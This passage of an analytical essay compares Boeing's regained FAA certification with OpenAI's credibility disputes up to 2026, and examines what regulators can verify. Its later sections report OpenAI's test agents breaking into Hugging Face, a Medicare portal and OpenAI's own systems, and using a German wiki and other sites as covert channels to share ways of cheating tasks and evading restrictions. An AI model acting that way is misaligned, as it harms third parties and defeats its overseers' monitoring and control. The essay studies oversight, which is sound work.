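Some families supported the 2025 agreement, but others argued that it let Boeing pay to avoid a conviction and escape independent monitoring. Michigan Public (2025) reported the objection that ending the case behind closed doors "erodes trust and weakens deterrence". Boeing and the government replied that the judge had to dismiss the charge, according to The Standard's *US judge approves Trump administrations decision to drop Boeing criminal case*. The government added that Boeing had improved and that the FAA was watching it more closely.

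Judge O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025 while agreeing with much of the criticism. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025) notes that the government had once insisted on a monitor because Boeing could not fix its culture alone, but now trusted Boeing to choose its own consultant. He also called the government's fear of losing at trial "unserious", since it held a signed confession. But he found that the prosecutors had acted in good faith, and the law did not let him overrule them merely because he disagreed.

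The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit and lost. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court held, over the families' objection, that prosecutors could still revive the charge if Boeing broke the new agreement. It declined to review the 2021 agreement because Boeing's breach had already ended it. *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal* (Chiem, 2026) reports that the families called this a "mootness" loophole that lets companies game the courts. They have a point, since Boeing's own breach put the earlier deal beyond the court's review, although it also exposed the company to prosecution. The court refused a rehearing in May 2026.

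Boeing thus avoided a conviction, but its 2025 agreement gives outsiders a firmer record of the company's conduct than Facebook's 2012 settlement did. The agreement forbids Boeing to contradict the facts it has admitted, whereas Facebook denied liability.

### How the FAA returned certification work

The FAA never removed all of Boeing's delegated authority. It took back particular tasks and returned them on separate timetables.

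| Date | What the FAA did | Stated reason or check |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Took over airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX | The two crashes |
| 2022 | Took over certificates for the 787 | Production quality problems |
| June 2025 | Extended Boeing's overall delegated authority for three years | None given in its later announcements |
| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue some MAX and 787 certificates, in alternate weeks | A review of production quality |
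| July 2026 | Returned all MAX and 787 certificates to Boeing | Eight months of comparable findings |

The alternating weeks were a simple and useful test because Boeing and the FAA dealt with the same factories over the same months. If the FAA had handed over every certificate at once, it could not have told whether a change in the number of defects found came from the factory or from a more lenient signer. At around 40 a month, Boeing would build more than 300 MAX aircraft in eight months, which should be enough to reveal a large difference between Boeing's findings and the FAA's. The FAA reported that the findings were comparable but gave no figures, so outsiders can't judge how close they were.

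The test still has limits. Boeing knew whether it or the FAA was responsible for the checks each week, and similar findings could mean that both missed the same faults. FAA inspectors also stayed in the factories, so the results show how Boeing performs under close supervision. The FAA (2025) said these inspectors would observe critical assembly stages and check that employees could report problems without fear of retaliation.

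The comparison is also better evidence of Boeing's competence than of its honesty. The company lost its MAX certificates after its pilots had hidden a design change from one part of the FAA. It regained them by showing consistent production, which doesn't show whether employees would now volunteer an awkward fact that no inspector could see. Boeing's disclosure of the false stamps is some evidence that they would, but the 2021 agreement required the company to report evidence of fraud.

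The FAA raised Boeing's production limit separately. The limit was still 38 aircraft a month in late September 2025, according to Particle.news' *FAA Restores Limited Certification Authority to Boeing*. The FAA then allowed increases, and *Boeing moves to advance 737 MAX production rate* (Corry, 2026) reported that Boeing was building between 42 and 47 a month by June 2026. By autumn, slow wing production was keeping the rate from settling at 47, according to Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. Because parts and labour can also limit output, a higher rate is a poor measure of the FAA's trust.

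In November 2026 the FAA added a new 737 assembly line in Everett, Washington, to Boeing's production certificate. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before delivering planes from the line or speeding up production.

Shareholders are also suing Boeing, alleging that it overstated its commitment to safe aircraft before the panel blew off. In July 2026 an appeals court withdrew the suit's class-action status, according to Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026), and the allegation remains unproven.

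### What AI regulators could copy

A government overseeing AI developers could start relying on a distrusted developer again one task at a time, as the FAA did with Boeing. It might accept the developer's own results on routine tests but require outsiders to test for dangerous abilities. Outsiders could also repeat some of the routine tests, and the developer could take on more of the testing if the results matched. This would be harder than it was with Boeing, because aircraft of one model are nearly identical and inspectors can compare each with an approved design. An AI developer releases far fewer models than Boeing builds aircraft, and each differs from the last, so a year of matching results would be weaker evidence about the next release.

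The MCAS case also suggests a rule that could apply outside manufacturing. The training group made its provisional decision on the assumption that Boeing would make no significant changes to the plane, but it had to rely on Boeing to report any. AI developers can likewise change a model after outsiders have tested it. A regulator could require them to report such changes to everyone who relied on the earlier results, and could treat those results as out of date until someone repeats the tests.

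The dispute over Boeing's monitor applies almost unchanged to AI developers, since any company would prefer a lenient checker. An audit may still be useful when the developer proposes the auditor, as long as a regulator can reject the choice, but the public would also need to see the findings.

The FAA's powers would be much harder to reproduce. It can keep a plane out of service by withholding a certificate, and its inspectors know what a properly built aircraft looks like. An evaluator who tests an AI model at the developer's invitation can publish a warning, if the contract allows it, but can't stop the release. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA to regain its certification work, but a distrusted AI developer can keep releasing models without satisfying the evaluator.

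## OpenAI from 2023 to mid-2026: disputed promises and demands for proof

By mid-2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had admitted far less than Boeing, which signed an account of its deception and may not contradict it. The best-known lawsuit over OpenAI's conduct ended without a ruling on its honesty. Its record consisted mostly of sworn accusations, press reports and promises that outsiders could not check. Officials and critics were using that record to demand proof even before July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

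### The board's statement about Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit board still controlled it in November 2023, when the directors fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Their announcement, quoted in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. Altman returned within days after staff protested, and two of the directors who had fired him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

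It is safer to treat the board's statement as an allegation by people who were well placed to know than as an admission by the company. Although a board speaks for its company, OpenAI soon took Altman back, and he disputes the charge.

More detail emerged in May 2026, when a lawsuit by Elon Musk went to trial. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. Toner testified that the firing had "no one single cause" but followed a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Newsday (2026). Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, confirmed that he had written to the board in 2023 about a "consistent pattern of lying", though he later regretted his part in the firing. Mira Murati, the former technology chief, said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model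 to skip an internal safety review, but she did not believe him. She also described him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Daily Journal reported that he also doubted candour was the directors' full reason for firing him, and pointed out that they had asked him to come back the next morning.

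Three former colleagues gave broadly similar accounts under oath, which is stronger evidence than anonymous complaints. However, Murati now runs a competing AI company, and Toner lost her board seat in the dispute. All three described conversations inside OpenAI, and none of their testimony shows that a public safety claim was false. Murati's account comes closest, because the public can't rely on an internal safety review if the chief executive can persuade staff to skip it.

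The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune (2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits. Michigan Public reported that the judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported their finding, but that finding concerned only the deadline for suing. OpenAI's win therefore did not clear Altman of the accusations or weaken the testimony.

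Two weeks after the verdict, Florida used the same accusations in a case about ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and Altman of misrepresenting the chatbot's safety, including to parents. As evidence of Altman's "pattern of deception", it cites a New Yorker article based on more than 100 interviews. The complaint repeats the article on this point, so the two are not separate evidence. But Florida is using a dispute over what Altman told his directors as a reason to doubt what OpenAI tells families.

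### A fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. A year later, five senators sent Altman a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) asking whether OpenAI would honour the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. The letter cites a Fortune report that OpenAI had never fulfilled the promise, but the breach has not been established.

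The senators described the promise as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, but OpenAI's announcement had covered 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. The difference grows as OpenAI adds computing power. Suppose it had 100 units in 2023 and 400 a year later. The senators' version would require 80 units for safety research, but the original would require only 20, or 5% of the new total, and OpenAI could leave most of that until 2027. Outsiders could not test either version without knowing how much computing power OpenAI had and how much its safety researchers used.

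Altman replied on X that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. He did not say what the current share was. "Safety efforts" could also include work that any product needs before launch, not only research on controlling very capable systems, so the restated pledge was easier to keep and harder to check.

In some of their 12 questions, the senators asked for things that could have settled their doubts, such as a percentage, documents, or government testers' access to the next model before its release. In others, they asked only for further assurances.

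OpenAI told the senators that it had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4 Omni, then its latest model, according to a Washington Post story in the Press Herald. That number doesn't show whether the experts had enough time, and the Post had earlier reported that OpenAI squeezed the model's safety testing into a week to meet a launch date. The company denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

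### The exit agreements

OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. In August 2024 Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had held a right to cancel this equity, and said that the right "was never used" and that the company had voided it in May. The claim that OpenAI never used the right is easier to test than most, since a former employee who had lost equity could come forward.

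It is less clear whether Altman knew about the clause. When it became public in May 2024, he said he had not known about it and should have. Vox then reported on company documents from April 2023, bearing his signature, that gave OpenAI broad power to take back former employees' equity. The signature makes his denial harder to believe but does not disprove it, because executives often sign long documents without reading every clause.

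These agreements damaged OpenAI's credibility on matters unrelated to equity. Former employees are among the few people outside the company who know what its safety tests found. If criticism could cost them much of their wealth, their silence is poor evidence that they have nothing to report. In the accountant experiment, a guilty applicant gained from a denial only if exposure was unlikely. Agreements like OpenAI's make exposure less likely, and can do so even if the company never carries out the threat.

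The senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce the agreements, and asked whether it would also drop any power to stop outspoken employees from selling their equity. In July 2024 whistleblowers disclosed a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission alleging that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from going to regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, then demanded the agreements. His staff had asked OpenAI for them twice in July and had not received them, according to the Press Herald. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to approach any government agency and that it had updated its paperwork. Grassley's request was a good one because anybody can compare an old contract with a new one, so OpenAI could have proved this particular reform with almost no effort.

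### Deaths, and a claim to have "mitigated" the risk

In September 2025, doubts about OpenAI shifted from its promises to its product. Several young people who used ChatGPT had died, and families had begun to sue. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, told the board that the deaths had "rightly shaken the American public's confidence" in OpenAI and its industry. They wrote that their offices would require and enforce safe deployment, according to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025). They had unusual leverage because they were then reviewing OpenAI's plan to change its corporate structure.

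No one disputes the deaths, but the courts must decide what part ChatGPT played in them. A person could also believe that OpenAI meant well and still doubt that its safeguards worked.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, took roughly that position. On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotic content for verified adults. In a New York Times essay, reprinted in DT Next as *Moral hazard*, Adler wrote that he believed OpenAI wanted its products to be safe but that users deserved more than its assurance. His team had banned erotic uses in 2021 after finding that more than 30% of players' conversations in a role-playing game built on OpenAI's models were explicitly lewd. It did so because of users' intense emotional attachments, which OpenAI lacked the tools to manage safely.

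Adler's best evidence came from earlier in 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that reinforced users' delusions. The company later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. According to Adler, such a test costs less than $10 in computing power. This competence failure bears directly on the later claim, because a company that did not test for one well-known problem may have missed others.

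That October, OpenAI published figures on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Adler objected that it gave no earlier figures for comparison, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps every quarter, like those that Meta, YouTube and Reddit publish on other kinds of harm. Such reports would at least show a trend, but Meta's hate speech figures show how a company can report a true number that leaves out most of the problem. If OpenAI changed how it identified users in distress, the reported share could fall even though users were no better off. An outside researcher would need a sample of conversations, with names removed, to rule this out.

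### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous rule

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI may have violated California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

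OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" and that the Midas Project had misread the rule (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). In its safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous. OpenAI interprets the rule as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said that proxy tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in the model.

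This defence is weakest on the test for autonomy. OpenAI acknowledges in the same report that it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so the decision to omit the safeguards rested on the company's judgement. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not meet the standard for a formal safeguards report. In its favour, OpenAI disclosed these limits itself, and critics based much of their case on what it had published.

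Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the rule did not look ambiguous to him. According to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Adler and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same view, though that account comes from the Midas Project itself. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The violation therefore remains an allegation, and whether it occurred depends on the meaning of a document that OpenAI wrote.

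Even if OpenAI read its rule correctly, it explained that reading only in the report that accompanied the release. A company that clarifies a rule before testing a model does not yet know which reading will suit it, but once a model has reached the threshold, outsiders can't tell a clarification from an exemption. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A regulator could treat safety frameworks the same way, which would give developers good reason to write clear rules.

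The dispute made OpenAI's safety claims somewhat less credible five months later, when its models attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) mentioned the February allegation when it reported that experts doubted whether the company had put the same safeguards in place. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three further violations in 2026. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI published a second framework in May to satisfy the law but then released models without the risk ratings this framework promised. OpenAI again said it was "confident" that it complied. It had published assessments under the older framework, but according to the Midas Project these did not cover loss of control over AI systems.

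### The restructuring conditions

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a large stake. California and Delaware allowed the change after securing concessions from OpenAI, and California's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) said that these would ensure "safety will be prioritized". The concessions were firmer than the computing pledge because OpenAI made them in a signed agreement with an official who could enforce it.

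On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only its mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can stop a model's release. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original plan.

In September 2026 the coalition reviewed 20 conditions individually (Not For Private Gain, 2026). It rated five as met and "presumed" that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It considered three potentially breached and one partly met, and could not yet judge the other three. After almost a year, outside observers could therefore confirm that OpenAI had met only a quarter of the conditions.

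| Condition | What outsiders knew by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| The safety committee can halt a release | Its chair testified that it had formally requested two delays |
| A second director sits only on the Foundation's board | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | The charter contains the rule, but the deliberations are private |
| The company gives the Foundation staff and resources | The agreement is secret, and no dedicated oversight staff are known |
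| The company reports publicly on its mission every year | None had appeared by early September, with the first due soon |
| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Nothing about the meetings is public |

The committee's delays are the best evidence that the conditions had some effect. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company had not resisted, and that requests for more information had delayed other models. Delays cost money, so they are more informative than another statement of commitment. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed or what the committee was worried about, so outsiders can't judge whether it intervened in the most serious cases.

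Not For Private Gain raised a greater concern about staffing, since the committee consists of part-time directors. At the trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. Money should not be the obstacle, since the Foundation has a stake worth close to $200 billion and, according to OpenAI, expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year.

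Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, was appointed about six weeks before the deadline for a second independent director. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the agreement, called this the bare minimum because the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. It also objected that several OpenAI leaders own stakes in the company's business partners. Outsiders have less reason to assume that directors who sit on both boards will judge safety questions fairly, though they may.

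Critics did not agree on every condition. *OpenAI Report Card* faulted OpenAI for dropping safety from its mission statement, a change that Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, dated to the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rated the condition on the mission as met, because OpenAI had announced no change since then. The omission of safety is weak evidence either way, since a company can write any mission statement, whatever it intends to do. Calvin, who disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework in February, also signed the coalition's review, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

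Officials had better access than the critics but also became dissatisfied. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that Bonta sued both the Foundation and the company in November 2026, accusing them of making deceptive safety claims. The suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its security incidents with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on this allegation. If it is true, the attorney general may be no better able than the coalition to confirm that OpenAI was meeting the eight conditions, which the coalition could only presume.

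## OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident: disclosure under suspicion

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Earlier disputes over OpenAI's honesty had concerned private conversations and promises that outsiders could not check, but this time another company had detected the intrusion and had its own records. Over the next ten weeks, OpenAI disclosed many of its own failures. However, it did not disclose one incident until outsiders exposed it, and it took at least four weeks to tell an Australian agency about another. Officials who read its assurances increasingly asked what it had left out.

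### Missed warnings and a late discovery

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI described several warnings that should have alerted it sooner. In late May an internal team noticed AI agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found an administrator-level break-in to an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

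Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an "autonomous AI agent system", according to The Decoder. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July then led OpenAI to identify its own agents as the source. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf dates the companies' first contact to about 20 July, but he might not have known about a routine customer enquiry.

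These dates suggest that OpenAI did not know about the intrusion and was not hiding it, since it went public two days after the alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the leaders who handled the 5 July break-in had not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. That would be a failure of competence, the kind that an apology repairs best. But the admission of 21 July is only weak evidence of candour, because Hugging Face had already gone to the FBI, and even a guarded company would then have had good reason to come forward.

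OpenAI then added to its account in stages. In late July it gave a short update and promised more "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026). In early August its staff told a security conference that the agents had broken into the company's own systems before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released the technical report with the missed warnings three weeks later. Reuters had already reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that earlier tests had shown warning signs.

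| 2026 | What the public learned | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | AI agents had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it |
| 21 July | The agents were OpenAI's | OpenAI announced it |
| Early August | The agents had first broken into OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI presented it at a conference |
| 26 August | Staff had seen warnings in May, June and early July | OpenAI published its technical report |
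| 4 September | Agents had taken over a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters revealed it |
| 9 September | Agents had left messages on more than ten other sites | Outside researchers and Reuters revealed it |
| 16 September | Models had misbehaved in six further cases | OpenAI published them |
| Late September | An agent had broken into an Australian Medicare portal | Australia's prime minister described it at the United Nations |

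A company could publish the same series of updates whether it was learning the facts slowly or releasing them reluctantly. To tell which, outsiders need to know when it learned each fact.

### The employees' emails

Some warnings reportedly came from OpenAI's own staff. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes emails that two employees sent to top executives months before the incident. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to a Chinese-language summary of the article by 杨 (2026), *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, the employees said that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

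OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company took every safety report seriously, had internal channels for raising concerns, and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. Independent researchers had told the Times that OpenAI at first disregarded the flaws they reported, a dispute that dated correspondence could settle.

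The Times saw the emails, but its account has not been confirmed. If it is accurate, the failure was more than a lack of skill. Unlike staff who misread an alert, executives who read a warning and keep to the schedule have made a choice. That choice involves no lie, but it weakens any later assurance that OpenAI will delay a release for safety.

The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded more broadly, in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026), that "we simply cannot trust OpenAI". He wrote that he had been warning of such a "nightmare" for three years, so his reaction is weak evidence of how the news affected people who had trusted the company until then.

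### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI also gave access to two staff members of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, who published their own report on 26 August. Published accounts differ on which dates OpenAI asked them to examine. Forlini wrote that the period was only 7 to 13 July, while Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, gave it as 26 June to 13 July.

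According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI set the investigation's dates as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the records the investigators reviewed were from 7 July or later. In practice, the investigation therefore covered about one week of the 18-day period.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, though the original plan was for two days at the end of July. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They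 concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

That check is valuable because, unlike other parts of the work, it didn't depend on OpenAI's word that the set was complete. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion, and the investigators warned that the agents made errors.

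OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important without acknowledgement. They stated that it had not. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclosed that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgements in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

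Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry where the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read thousands of pages of logs (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, objected that groups like METR depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions and sharing more data on request.

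Wildeford's comparison overstates the loss of evidence, since most of the relevant transcripts survived and the investigators reviewed them unredacted, either directly or using software. He is right that OpenAI had more control than crash investigators would give an airline, because it chose the dates, the questions and the length of the visit. The investigators' praise makes sense if the alternative was OpenAI's unsupported account, and nothing obliged the company to let them in.

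The restrictions matter most for questions about OpenAI itself. The seven agreed questions covered which models took part, what they did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, its planned repairs and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. Their work is therefore good evidence about the agents' behaviour in one week of July, but it offers almost no support for an assurance that nothing similar had happened elsewhere.

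### The German wiki

A similar incident had occurred on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). From May 2026, OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000, using the site to exchange ways of cheating on their tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. Outside researchers discovered the edits in late August, and Reuters published Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* on 4 September.

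Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people said some colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted efforts to widen the company's investigation. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged investigation. The day after the story appeared, it acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the incident but did not give the date it had found out. The researchers suspect staff knew by June, because the edits stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. That evidence is circumstantial and does not show how far up the company the news travelled.

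OpenAI argued that the wiki had nothing to do with Hugging Face, so a report on Hugging Face would not have covered it, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. Both points are true but incomplete. OpenAI had described the general behaviour on 26 August, when it mentioned "rare cases" in which agents had found side channels for collaborating during training. But its example was a hypothetical message hidden in a web address, and it named no site, so a reader could not have guessed that the agents had filled a stranger's website with thousands of posts.

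The defences are weaker against people who had asked directly. On 10 August Casar wrote to OpenAI and asked, among other things, how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation and how often they had acted outside their permitted boundaries. OpenAI's reply of 31 August mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote, but according to Casar the company declined to describe or count them. If Reuters' sources are right about the timing, OpenAI knew about the wiki when it wrote that footnote. Cruise had waited for regulators to ask about the worst part of its crash, but OpenAI left the wiki incident out of its reply even after being asked in writing.

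The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki, but would not give the date. EU law requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the Commission could demand the information. The date would show whether OpenAI told the Commission about the wiki before it told the public, or only after the press had exposed it.

On 9 September, Satter and Seetharaman reported in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* that independent investigators had found similar messages on more than ten other sites. The investigators' counts ran as high as 23, though Reuters could not verify every site. The harm was small. Reuters judged the activity closer to spam than to hacking, and DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up. Helmut Leitner, who hosts the wiki and five other affected sites, said OpenAI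 had not contacted him. This silence probably damaged OpenAI's credibility more than the posts did, because it gave outsiders a reason to doubt that the August reports were complete.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI told Reuters for the same article that its wider review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". That day, US time, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance, about a break-in to one of the agency's websites.

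Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June UTC), the agent broke into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. OpenAI's email reached the agency on 10 September, Canberra time, nearly 12 weeks after the break-in and at least 29 days after the team recorded it.

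The statement to Reuters was probably true, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. But the wording let OpenAI leave out a government website that it already knew its agent had entered.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | Had outsiders found it first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 19–20 July | 20 July | Yes |
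| Medicare portal | By 12 August | 10 September | No |
| German wiki | Reportedly by August | The host had heard nothing by 9 September | Reportedly not |

OpenAI moved fastest in the case that outsiders had already detected, as one would expect from a company that discloses when it fears exposure. The accountant experiment suggested the same incentive. But OpenAI may have dealt with the most serious incident first, and three cases are too few to tell which explanation is right. Even the second explanation would not excuse the Medicare delay, because the portal had a flaw that let a visitor run instructions on the server without a password, and someone else could have used it while OpenAI waited.

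The Australian government added to the delay. OpenAI had written to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard a week after that. According to Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. The breach also strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

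### How officials answered OpenAI's assurances

American officials had begun to ask for proof before the wiki or Medicare incidents became public. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general sent Altman a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They blamed OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to make its products safe, without trying to decide between incompetence and bad faith. They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, protect whistleblowers, and stop tests of this kind until it had shown it could control them.

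The first two demands would be useful whether or not one trusts OpenAI. Courts can punish a company that destroys evidence after being told to preserve it, and concealment is riskier when employees who report it are protected. The demand to stop testing is harder to defend. OpenAI uses these tests to find out how dangerous a model is and which safeguards it needs, so a halt would leave the company and the public knowing less. The attorneys general could instead have asked for an outside engineer to confirm that the test environment was sealed.

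Casar's dispute with OpenAI shows most clearly how a sceptical official treats a disclosure. OpenAI's reply of 31 August referred him to its conference talk, its blog post and the published investigations. He called this "insufficient" two days later and set a new deadline of 15 September. In Casar's view, six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for releasing the logs. His list of unanswered questions included:

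- how OpenAI had rated the models' risk under its safety framework, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test;
- whether earlier tests had disconnected monitoring systems, as the press had reported;
- whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any other government agency about the incident;
- whether it had identified every unauthorised action by the models, and how it knew.

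Someone with access to the records could check the answer to each of these. Casar also asked for a commitment to guardrails that would guarantee the incident never happens again. No company could honestly give that guarantee, though it would be easy to give dishonestly. The full logs may contain working attack methods and other companies' credentials, but government experts could inspect them in confidence.

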